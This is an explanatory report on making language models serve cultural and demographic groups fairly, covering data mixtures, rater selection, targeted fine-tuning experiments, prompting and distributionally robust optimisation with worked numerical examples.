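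*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) found less harm from adding languages. The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and increased the number of languages from 25 to 400. With natural shares, the loss in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With α = 0.3, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss in other languages rose by up to 0.1. The researchers blame the noisy text in very small languages, which temperature sampling amplifies. But with natural shares, those languages make up so little of the training data that adding them could hardly hurt the others, so the stable loss in English does not show that the model learned them well.

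They also trained smaller models on 30 languages and varied the share of English. When the total amount of text was fixed, performance in the other languages began to fall once English exceeded about 40%. When they kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added more English, English could reach 60% with little effect on the others. So for these languages, the amount of text mattered more than its share of the total.

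This differs from the worked example, where a larger share for A always pulled the model away from B. Here the language is identifiable from the text, so the model can learn separate predictions for Polish and English without compromising between them. Cultural groups that write in the same language are harder to separate, so results for languages may not apply to them.

### Dividing a data budget between groups

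When new data is expensive, a developer has to decide how much to collect from each group. Survey statisticians have studied a similar problem for almost a century. In stratified sampling, they divide a population into groups, sample each one separately, and then weight the results by each group's share of the population. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published an influential account of how to choose the sample sizes. To estimate the average for the whole population as precisely as possible, a group's share of the sample should be proportional to:

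population share × standard deviation within the group

A group needs more interviews the more its members disagree, but the best split also depends on what the survey is for. In the yes-or-no example, the standard deviations are 0.40 for A and 0.46 for B. B should get about 11% of the interviews if the survey is meant to estimate the rate across the whole population, which is barely more than B's 10% share of that population. B would need 57% if the survey is meant to estimate each group's own rate with equal precision.

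Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, apply similar reasoning to training data. They model a group's loss as:

R_g = c_g × n_g^(−a) + d_g × n^(−b) + e_g

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total number from all groups. The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group's own examples, such as the names of local dishes. The second covers what it can learn from any group's examples, such as basic grammar. The third is the loss that remains however much data there is.

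Suppose the aim is the lowest average loss over the whole population, in which group g has a share π_g. An extra example from a group reduces that average by less the more examples the group already has. At the best split, one more example is equally valuable whichever group it comes from, which happens when each group's share of the training data is proportional to:

(π_g × c_g)^(1/(a + 1))

If a = 1 and c_g is the same for both groups, a group with 10% of the population should supply √0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9) = 25% of the data. Even a developer who cares only about average performance should therefore over-sample the minority, because the model learns the most from a group's first examples.

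This seems to conflict with the worked example, where raising B's share made the average loss worse. The formula assumes that more data from one group never makes the model worse for another. That is plausible for facts about festivals, but not for survey questions that the groups answer differently when the model can't tell the groups apart. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in their own experiments on images of skin lesions, where removing the largest source (7,401 of the 16,965 training images) made the model slightly more accurate on images from the other sources.

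They also tested whether a small pilot sample could reveal the best split. They fitted the formula to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then used it to choose the mix for a larger training set. On average, this mix gave a lower loss for the worse-off genre than equal shares or population shares did, without raising the overall loss. But when the new training set was eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten trials. A pilot sample can suggest which group needs more data, but it is too unreliable for setting exact quotas.

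In image tasks, reweighting helped most when a group had very little data, but it helped less than choosing a better split of the data. None of these experiments involved training a large language model, so they support the general principle more strongly than any particular numbers.

Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting more data from a group may subject its members to surveillance or bypass their consent. This is a serious problem for communities that publish little online, where the easiest source of more text might be private messages or recordings. More data also won't help if the labels misrepresent the group. Rolf and colleagues suggest that if a group seems to need far more data than its share of the population, the developer should ask why, since improving the model might work better than collecting more data.

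### Choosing who gives feedback

Post-training often uses people's judgements about which answers are better, so a developer can also choose whose judgements to collect. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate their answers. The participants held 8,011 conversations and completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from a model.

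Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar number of places. If they had recruited from the whole online platform at once, most participants outside Britain and the United States would have been from Europe and North America. They also recruited samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, sex and ethnicity. Even so, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. The two census-matched samples added to the Western skew, because the platform offered such samples only for those countries.

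The researchers used the ratings to test how much it matters who gives feedback. They repeatedly drew a small group of Americans, found the model that group rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Some groups were random samples of 10 to 100 people. Others were made up of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population poorly. Groups drawn from only one demographic category tended to make worse choices for people outside it, which an average over the whole population could hide. Choices made by 100 white people were slightly better for Americans as a whole than choices made by a representative sample of 100, but worse for non-white Americans.

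No choice of raters solved the problem completely. When participants saw answers from the most popular model alongside those of three random competitors, they rated it highest at most 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred another model. The test also involved choosing only among finished models, so while it gives good reason to sample raters carefully, it does not show how much training on more representative feedback would change a model.

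### Giving people different answers to choose from

Recruiting a diverse group of raters achieves little if the answers they compare are too similar. Suppose group B mostly wants the answer "no" but has to choose between two versions of "yes". B's ratings may show which wording the group prefers, but they can't show that it prefers "no", even if they are given nine times the weight.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that this happens in practice. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, participants chose among four answers. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3, one was balanced, and two expressed opposite values on an axis such as traditional to secular. The researchers then gave the same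 requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge where their answers fell on these axes.

In every country, people's preferences varied widely around the balanced answer. The models' English answers were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. These open-ended answers support the earlier evidence of a shared lean, which came from surveys with fixed options. However, the main analysis left out cases where people chose the Llama answer, which may make people look less like the models than they are. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted towards traditional values in Hindi.

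Developers usually produce candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times and letting chance vary the wording. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way included one expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Making word choice more random did not reliably make the values more varied. When they instead asked the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the prompt named no particular values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

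To test whether this affects what a model can learn, they built three datasets from PRISM's opening questions. The first used answers sampled independently from a single model, the second used PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated answers from one model. GPT-4o chose the answer in each set that best matched a given value, such as tradition. The researchers trained models on these choices with several methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

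Models fine-tuned on either set of independently sampled answers expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original model about as often as chance would predict. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated answers did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Negatively correlated answers from one model were therefore more useful than independent answers from 21 models. Because the same AI judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, the experiment shows that the models could learn a signal in the training data, but not that real users from any country would prefer the resulting models.

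Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, 66% of them in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can examine where they disagree. PRISM, by comparison, has 27,172 interactions, almost all in English. But Community Alignment covers only the five countries in the survey. It has no national sample from Africa or the Middle East, where survey comparisons have found some of the largest gaps between people's answers and those of models.

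## Does targeted data close cultural gaps in practice?

Targeted data has narrowed some cultural gaps, mostly in small and medium-sized models. But the gains often appear on only one kind of test, and training a model for one group can make it worse for another. In the most direct comparison, several targeted datasets did no better than a prompt specifying which culture the model should answer for.

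### Sixty-three personas and one question

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) contains the most direct test of training for the worst-served groups. It compared three downloadable models' answers with people's answers in the World Values Survey: Gemma3-12B from Google, Bielik-11B-v3 from the Polish consortium SpeakLeash, and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba in China. The numbers before "B" are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

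The researchers grouped survey respondents in China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, and kept the 63 groups with at least ten respondents. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which is missing from the survey's seventh wave. For each group, they gave the models a short description of a person with those characteristics (a persona) and asked 100 times how important God is in that person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10.

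They measured misalignment with the normalised Wasserstein distance. This is the average number of points by which the model's answers would have to move to match the spread of people's answers, divided by 9, the longest possible move:

distance = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|

The sum runs from k = 1 to k = 9, and F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. Suppose half of a group answers 1 and half answers 10, while the model always answers 5. To match the group, half of the model's answers would have to move down four points and half up five. The average move is 4.5 points out of a possible 9, so the distance is 0.5. Comparing the averages (5 against 5.5) would miss almost all of this difference.

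These were the mean distances before any fine-tuning, which means further training on a small dataset:

| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its home country, and Qwen did worst on China. Chinese respondents average 2.8 on this question and 52% of them answer 1, but Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 for them. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that raters in post-training preferred answers that sounded respectful of religion. They did not test this, for example by questioning a version of Qwen from before post-training.

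They also discount the low distances between Chinese answers and those of Bielik and Gemma. Chinese answers cluster at the low end of the scale, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer can match them more easily than the widely spread American ones. That is true, but the model's usual answer must also be low for this to happen.

Czolgowski and Iyasele write that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every persona, but this cannot be true of the Chinese personas. The distance between two sets of answers is at least the difference between their averages divided by 9. If Gemma had answered 7 for China, the distance would be at least about (7 − 2.8)/9 = 0.47. They measured only 0.199, so Gemma's answers for China must have been much lower.

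### Fine-tuning for the worst-served

The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik and Qwen, each on the five personas it served worst. They left Gemma out because the software they ran it on did not give access to its parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter.

Bielik's five targets were all Americans aged 18 to 64, and Qwen's were all Chinese men. The training data consisted of 1,180 question-and-answer pairs for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen, and training took less than 15 minutes. The researchers left out every question about religion so that the models couldn't memorise the test answer. They trained the models only on each group's most common answer, so the data contained nothing about how much a group's members disagree, even though the Wasserstein distance depends on that.

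This table shows how the distances changed, as an average of each persona's percentage change:

| Personas | Bielik: change | Bielik: better / worse | Qwen: change | Qwen: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five targets | −16.8% | 5 / 0 | +13.9% | 1 / 4 |
| Other Chinese | +50.2% | 3 / 20 | +27.6% | 2 / 16 |
| Slovak | −10.4% | 20 / 3 | +1.6% | 9 / 10 |
| Other American | +6.3% | 6 / 6 | −13.5% | 15 / 1 |

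Fine-tuning improved all five of Bielik's targets, but its five worst-served personas were now all Chinese, four of them aged 65 or over. The distance for Chinese men over 65 with little education more than tripled to 0.439, which is higher than the 0.365 of the worst American target before training. Bielik's average distance over all 63 personas also rose, from about 0.232 to 0.245, so the fine-tuning made it worse both on average and in the worst case.

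Improvements for Slovak personas offset much of the harm to Chinese personas, so the average distance across the 58 untargeted personas rose by only 0.019, which was not statistically significant. A developer who looked only at that average could have missed the harm.

Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik learned how the targeted Americans tend to answer surveys, but the rest of the results better fit a simpler explanation, that the adapter raised Bielik's answers for everyone. Bielik had been answering too low for Americans. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 90% of its answers were 5, whereas 37% of the men answered 10. A general rise would make its answers more accurate for these men and for Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans, but less accurate for Chinese personas. If Bielik had learned something specific to Americans, the 12 other American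 personas should have improved too, but only half of them did.

Qwen's failure is harder to explain, because its answers for the worst-served Chinese men moved even higher after training on data from Chinese respondents. The researchers suggest that Qwen is too small, or that its post-training was too strong to overcome. It is also possible that an adapter trained on answers about politics and family learned which answer numbers are common and nothing relevant to religion.

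These results all come from a single survey question with one wording of the prompt. Wording alone can shift cultural survey scores, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The reversal between Americans and Chinese is more convincing, since 20 of 23 Chinese personas got worse and 20 of 23 Slovak ones got better.

### Filtering data or labelling it

Developers could also look for cultural material in data they already have. Sahu and colleagues tagged the cultural content in training datasets and tried two ways of using the tags in post-training.

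In the first experiment, the team further trained Tiny Aya Global, a finished multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on only the examples tagged as cultural. The full dataset had 3.1 million examples, drawn from about 50,000 English prompts and their translations into 66 other languages. Filtering kept 474,800 examples, which may represent only about 7,000 different prompts, since each prompt appears in up to 67 languages.

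In the second experiment, the researchers trained the base version of the model on all 3.1 million examples, with or without markers. A marker is a short label showing, for example, that a text is about social norms in Korea. They placed markers after each prompt and before each answer, then randomly removed many of them so that the model would also work without them.

The evaluation used five benchmarks. NormAd tests whether a model can judge if someone's behaviour in an everyday situation is acceptable in a given country. BLEnD tests knowledge of everyday life in 16 countries and regions. The other three cover school mathematics, general knowledge and social stereotypes.

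| Test | Finished model | Change after cultural filtering | Base model trained on all data | Change with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |
| Stereotypes | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |

Filtering brought almost no cultural benefit and cost five points in mathematics. Markers look much better, but their main gain depends on how the researchers ran the test. Sahu and colleagues also ran NormAd in English, and with an instruction to reason before answering:

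| NormAd version | Before and after filtering | Without and with markers |
|---|---|---|
| Many languages, direct answer | 70.8 → 71.0 | 65.4 → 73.4 |
| Many languages, reasoning first | 72.6 → 73.0 | 68.6 → 64.7 |
| English, direct answer | 74.3 → 77.7 | 72.6 → 75.4 |
| English, reasoning first | 74.9 → 76.1 | 70.6 → 66.9 |

The headline figures come from the first row, which is the best case for markers and the worst for filtering. Averaged across all four versions, filtering gained 1.3 points and markers gained 0.8. Markers helped only when the model answered directly. Perhaps writing the labels first acts as a brief reasoning step that interferes with longer reasoning, but the experiment did not test this.

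Neither labelling nor filtering improved scores on BLEnD. This would be expected if the model lacks the facts being tested, because neither method adds any. For example, labelling a question as being about Ethiopia doesn't give the model information about what Ethiopians eat for breakfast. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point may be chance.

### Data made for the purpose

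Other researchers have created new cultural training data. *CultureLLM* (2024) starts with 50 of the 294 questions in the World Values Survey, rewritten by hand. A language model produces variations on them, and the researchers train a separate model for each culture. CultureBank (2024) instead collects descriptions of cultural practices from TikTok and Reddit.

Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *CAReDiO*, argue that such datasets often miss what is central to a culture, or fail to separate it from its neighbours. Their method has a language model write and repeatedly improve its own questions and answers. The model plays 21 people who know the culture, including ordinary members and experts, and scores each candidate answer for how strongly it points to that culture:

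score = ln P(culture | question, answer) − ln P(culture | question)

If the probability of China is 20% given the question alone and 60% once the answer is added, the score is ln 3, or 1.10. An answer that leaves the probability at 20% scores 0. A second score rewards answers that differ from those the model gives for other cultures. The model keeps the best answers, rewrites the questions to suit them, and repeats the process.

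The researchers compared this with older datasets, using 1,000 examples per culture wherever possible. They also included a baseline without any training, in which a prompt told the model to answer as someone from the culture. This table gives the average score out of 100 on five tests of cultural knowledge, opinions and conversation:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
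| No adaptation | 53.2 | 57.8 | 61.1 |
| Culture named in the prompt | 59.4 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| CultureLLM | 58.3 | 68.1 | not tested |
| CultureBank | 56.5 | 66.6 | 72.0 |
| CAReDiO | 62.5 | 70.0 | 73.4 |

Naming the culture in the prompt produced most of the improvement in every model. Neither of the 2024 datasets beat this prompt on average, and CAReDiO added 1.0 to 3.1 points. GPT-5 scored 74.1 with the prompt alone, higher than every model the team fine-tuned.

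In Qwen, about two thirds of CAReDiO's advantage over the prompt comes from one of the five tests, in which raters scored answers to questions from the PRISM conversations. Native speakers from the United States, China, Japan and Poland also preferred its answers, which makes the result more credible. But all four countries have a lot of text online, and each had only three raters.

Letting a model play the members of a culture is also risky, because the answers most distinctive of a country may be clichés, and the 21 simulated experts share any stereotypes the model has. Still, models trained with CAReDiO do seem to learn something specific to their target culture. On an opinion test covering China, Japan and South Korea, they scored 5.3 points higher on that culture than on the other two, compared with a difference of 2.4 points for CulturePark, an older dataset.

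### Survey answers and stories

CultureLLM's reliance on surveys is a particular problem, because a model can learn to repeat a country's survey answers without learning how people there live. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, CultureLLM raised Qwen's score on the World Values Survey from 59.7 to 65.5, but lowered its score on the harder version of a cultural knowledge test from 38.9 to 34.8.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether survey data affects a different task, recognising offensive posts. They trained ten adapters, each for one culture, and ran every adapter on every culture's posts. If an adapter had learned what Koreans find offensive, it should do better on Korean posts than the other nine. The researchers measured this with a distinctiveness score:

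distinctiveness = average over cultures of (score of the culture's own adapter / score of the best adapter)

If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean posts and the best adapter scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75 (30/40). With survey data alone, the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.76. Adding NormAd's stories to the training data raised this to 0.89. It also raised the model's F1 score for finding offensive posts from 29.6 to 40.9. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms.

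Of the other two models, Gemma's F1 score rose only from 39.2 to 40.0, and Qwen's fell from 48.1 to 47.7. In Adilazuarda and colleagues' figures, adding stories to the survey data consistently made models more culturally distinct than survey data alone. When they added Wikipedia articles as well, distinctiveness was lower than with survey data alone in two of the three models and no higher in the third. These results don't support their conclusion that encyclopedia articles also consistently increase distinctiveness.

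The distinctiveness score is also flawed because ten identical adapters would tie for best on every culture and get a perfect score of 1. Qwen's score of 0.92 with survey data might therefore mean that its adapters differ very little.

Some of the apparent cultural gains came from a drop in invalid answers, such as those that were nonsense or ignored the instructions. The share of invalid answers from the post-trained Llama fell from 21% before training on surveys to 11% afterwards. A model can score higher on a cultural test just by learning to answer in the required format.

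### Naming the culture in the prompt

Telling a model whose perspective to take requires almost no effort, and it helped for most countries in Tao and colleagues' study. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that it helped for 71% to 81% of countries with later GPT models.

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five open-weight models. They also tried to find better prompts automatically. In their best method, a second model proposes instructions, software tries them out on four fifths of the countries, and the one with the smallest average distance wins. The researchers then test it on the remaining countries. These are the average distances from the countries' positions on the map:

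| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of…" | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The plain sentence reduced the distance in all five models, by between 29% and 56%. The optimised prompt did better than the plain sentence in four models, but worse in Llama 3.3. Optimisation also depended on a capable model to propose the instructions. When a model with one billion parameters proposed them, the optimised prompt did worse than the plain sentence for Gemma.

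Eren and colleagues report that some prompts improved the average while worsening the match for particular countries, a predictable result of choosing a prompt by its average distance. For GPT-OSS 120B, the optimised prompt brought the model 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States, which it already resembled.

The researchers also held back some countries for the test, but they didn't hold back any questions. They judged each prompt on the same ten survey questions that the software had used to choose it, so the prompts may not help with anything else. A model could answer those ten questions like a Jordanian and still give a Jordanian user the advice it would give a Dane.

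Naming a country in the prompt can also fail outright, because a prompt can only elicit what the model has learned and can use. Every prompt in Czolgowski and Iyasele's study named a country, yet Qwen still described elderly Chinese men as religious.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The number of examples explains little of the difference in scores. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, most of the datasets had the same number of examples per culture, yet Qwen's average score ranged from 56.5 to 62.5. CAReDiO reached its best score on the PRISM questions with only 100 examples per culture.

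The content of the training examples seems to matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Yuu Jinnai in which a model trained on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese text reflecting Western norms. This fits the disappointing results of several models adapted to Indian languages.

Success also depends on what the model already knows. Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, started from the observation that a model sometimes answers a question about a country correctly in the local language but not in English. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the same questions several times in both languages and treated the language with the more consistent answers as the more reliable one. They translated that language's most typical answer and trained the model to give it in the other language, which added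 no new facts to the data.

Training on about 5,000 cultural examples raised the model's average score on BLEnD in English from 53.6 to 58.9, with improvements in all 16 countries and regions. Picking answers at random, rather than from the more consistent language, raised the score only to 55.9, so the choice of language accounted for more than half of the gain. Targeted training can therefore work without new information if the model has the knowledge but can't use it in the language of the question.

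In local languages, the average score barely moved, from 45.7 to 45.9. Scores rose by 9 points for Spain but fell by about 3 points each for Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese, which together made up less than 1% of the cultural data. The model already had little knowledge in these languages, and training mainly on others made it perform worse in them. Improving results for such groups may require collecting new material.

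The last difference is whether a correction affects only the group it is meant for. Czolgowski and Iyasele used Bielik's American adapter for every persona, so it affected Chinese personas too. Adilazuarda and colleagues switched on a different adapter for each culture, which prevents that kind of harm as long as the developer knows which culture applies. Chatbot developers usually don't know this about their users.

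If one set of parameters must serve everyone, the developer has to monitor the model's performance for untargeted groups during training. Czolgowski and Iyasele propose adding a penalty to the training loss whenever that performance drops, but they have not tried it.

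## How does distributionally robust optimisation work, and when does it fail?

Czolgowski and Iyasele chose the five personas that Bielik served worst, trained on them, and ended up with a different worst-served group. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead updates its target throughout training, giving more weight to the data where the loss is highest. This can help small groups a great deal, but it achieves little if the model can memorise its training data, and it can backfire if one group's data is mostly noise.

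### The objective and the ambiguity set

Average-loss training assumes that the mixture of people and texts a model meets in use will match its training data. Under DRO, the developer instead specifies an ambiguity set, U, of distributions that the model might meet. Training then looks for the parameters θ with the lowest expected loss under the worst of those distributions:

min_θ max_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[loss(θ)]

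Here E_Q[loss(θ)] is the mean loss on examples drawn from the distribution Q. For a given θ, the inner maximum finds the distribution in U on which the model's mean loss is highest. The outer minimum finds the θ that makes this worst-case loss as low as possible.

DRO's behaviour depends heavily on U. If U contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as average-loss training. If it contains every possible distribution, the worst one contains only the hardest example, which might be gibberish. Very wide sets therefore tend to produce pessimistic models optimised for implausible situations. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses group DRO to avoid this, restricting U to mixtures of predefined groups.

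With two groups, a mixture that takes a share w from B has the loss (1 − w)R_A + wR_B. A weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the higher loss. With m groups, the objective becomes:

min_θ max(R_1(θ), …, R_m(θ))

Minimising the worst group's loss limits the average loss however the mix of users changes. If a service with 10% Nigerian users later has 60%, its average loss still cannot exceed the worst group's loss. This guarantee holds only if the members and texts within each group stay the same.

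### Protecting groups without labels

Many services don't know which group a user belongs to, but they can train on the fraction of examples with the highest loss, whichever groups those come from. Suppose every group supplies at least 20% of the data. Of ten examples, eight have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have losses of 1.0 and 2.0. The worst 20% have a mean loss of 1.5. Each group has at least two of the ten examples, so no group's mean loss can be higher than that. Reducing the mean loss of the worst 20% therefore lowers the upper limit on every group's mean loss.

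Hashimoto and colleagues use a smoother version of this idea. Their ambiguity set contains all distributions within a certain chi-square distance of the training distribution, P:

distance = E_P[(Q/P − 1)²]

The ratio Q/P is the factor by which Q makes an example more or less common. In practice, the researchers train the model to minimise E_P[max(loss − t, 0)²], where t is a threshold. Examples with a loss below t have no influence, and the others have more influence the further their loss is above t. With t = 0.95, the value used in a simulation, an example with a loss of 1.95 counts ten times as much as one with a loss of 1.05.

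The developer doesn't need to know the groups but must choose α, the smallest share of the data a group can have and still be protected. Hashimoto and colleagues then include every distribution within a distance of (1/α − 1)² from the population as a whole, which is 81 when α is 10%. This is much more than necessary, because a group with 10% of the data can be at most 1/0.1 − 1 = 9 away, so they include many distributions that no group of that size could have.

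In their simulation, the researchers repeatedly retrained a classifier on data from users who tended to leave when it made mistakes. Average-loss training usually lost accuracy on the minority after about 300 rounds, while DRO kept it at about 80%. They also asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets written in African-American or Standard American English using simple autocomplete systems. From the workers' ratings, they estimated that DRO would raise median satisfaction with autocomplete for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. The workers were copying other people's tweets, though, so their ratings may differ from those of people who write in that dialect.

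A high loss is also an unreliable sign of belonging to a minority. In the yes-or-no example from earlier, group A supplies 90% of the data and says yes 80% of the time, while group B supplies 10% and says yes 30% of the time. If the model minimises average loss by predicting 75% yes, everyone who says no has a loss of 1.39 and everyone who says yes has a loss of 0.29, whichever group they belong to. The 10% with the highest loss therefore all say no, but 72% of the people who say no belong to A, the majority group.

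Training on that worst-off 10% would lower the model's probability of yes from 0.75 to 0.50. The result would be the same if B did not exist and everyone belonged to A. The method protects people who give uncommon answers, whether or not they belong to the group a developer has in mind. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise against using their method for high-stakes decisions such as loans. They also warn that outliers, including examples planted by an attacker, can look just like a neglected minority.

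### Group DRO step by step

When the training examples have group labels, group DRO can target the groups directly. The model doesn't receive the labels, either in training or in use. They only determine how much each example counts. Sagawa and colleagues give every group a weight and repeat these steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with an equal chance for each, and draw one of its examples.
2. Calculate the model's loss on the example, then multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
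3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with the size of the adjustment proportional to the group's weight.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the weight update for all groups at once:

new w_g = w_g × exp(η × R_g) / Σ_k w_k × exp(η × R_k)

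Suppose A and B start with equal weights of 0.5, their losses are 1.0 and 2.0, and η is 0.5. The calculation is:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| exp(0.5 × loss) | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| Old weight × exp(0.5 × loss) | 0.82 | 1.36 |
| New weight, after dividing by 2.18 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

If the losses stayed the same, B's weight would reach 0.73 after the second update and more than 0.99 after the tenth. But the losses usually change, because giving B more weight lowers its loss and may raise A's. The weights stop changing once the two losses are equal, since both weights then grow by the same factor.

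An earlier version of group DRO trained at each step on whichever group had the highest average loss. Sagawa and colleagues sometimes found this unstable, so their version changes the group weights gradually. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, they prove an upper bound on the expected error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so four times as many steps halve the bound. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, but the algorithm worked well on them in the experiments and added less than 5% to the running time.

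### The two-group example completed

In the yes-or-no example, the model gives everyone the same probability of yes, q. The difference between the two groups' losses is:

R_A − R_B = 0.5 × ln((1 − q)/q)

The two losses are equal at q = 0.50, where both are 0.693. A higher q would raise B's loss and a lower q would raise A's, so 0.50 minimises the worst loss. Average-loss training would also give q = 0.50 if A had 40% of the weight and B had 60%, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50.

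However, 0.50 is 30 points from A's true rate and only 20 points from B's. Group DRO has overcorrected because B's answers are harder to predict. Predicting B's true rate exactly still gives a loss of 0.611, compared with 0.500 for A, so B's loss can be higher than A's even when the model fits B better.

A fairer comparison uses excess loss, which subtracts the lowest loss possible for each group. The two excess losses are equal when:

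0.5 × ln((1 − q)/q) = 0.500 − 0.611

The solution is q ≈ 0.555, almost the same as the 0.55 that equal sampling gave. It leaves the model about 25 points from each group.

| Training objective | Probability of yes | Gap from A | Gap from B | Loss for A | Loss for B | Equivalent weights, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 75% | 5 points | 45 points | 0.507 | 1.057 | 90% and 10% |
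| Worst loss | 50% | 30 points | 20 points | 0.693 | 0.693 | 40% and 60% |
| Worst excess loss | 55.5% | 24.5 points | 25.5 points | 0.633 | 0.743 | 51% and 49% |
| Best answers if the prompt reveals the group | 80% for A, 30% for B | 0 points | 0 points | 0.500 | 0.611 | not needed |

In this example, knowing who is asking helps more than any choice of weights. The last row is better for both groups than either kind of robust training, because a clue such as a country name removes the conflict between the groups. With the clue, the average loss at the original 90:10 mix is 0.511, compared with 0.562 for the best single answer.

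Plain group DRO may not find those answers, though. B's loss can never fall below 0.611, so reducing A's loss below that level does not improve the objective. If the model answers 0.3 for B, any answer for A between about 0.58 and 0.94 gives the same objective value. B also keeps gaining weight, so training does less and less to improve the answer for A. Using excess loss solves this problem because only answers of 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B bring both groups' excess to zero.

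### When one group's data is noisy

The overcorrection gets much worse when one group's data is close to random. Suppose 99% of A say yes, but careless translation has scrambled B's answers so badly that 49% say yes. Minimising the worst loss still gives 0.50, as it does whenever one group is above 50% and the other is below. This is the same as putting 98% of the weight on B. The model barely improves for B, whose answers it can't predict anyway, and is now 49 points from A.

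Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, describe the same problem with photographs from bad cameras. A model trained for the worst group would make small gains on those pictures and do much worse on all the others. They therefore subtract a reference value, r_g, from each group's loss:

min_θ max_g (R_g(θ) − r_g)

If r_g is the best loss achievable on group g, the quantity in brackets is the excess loss. In the example with scrambled answers, minimising the worst excess loss gives about 0.78 and puts 58% of the weight on A, so the unpredictable group no longer dominates.

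In real data, though, nobody knows the best achievable loss for each group. Słowik and Bottou suggest training a separate model on each group and using its loss as the reference, which they admit takes a lot of computation. It is also risky for small groups. A model trained on very little Yoruba text will do badly on new text, so its loss will be too high a reference. Subtracting that loss would make the Yoruba group look better served than it is, and DRO would give the group too little weight.

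A model can do well on a small group's training examples but badly on new ones. To counter this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's number of training examples and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.2 for a group of 100 examples and 0.02 for a group of 10,000. On one image dataset, the adjustment raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

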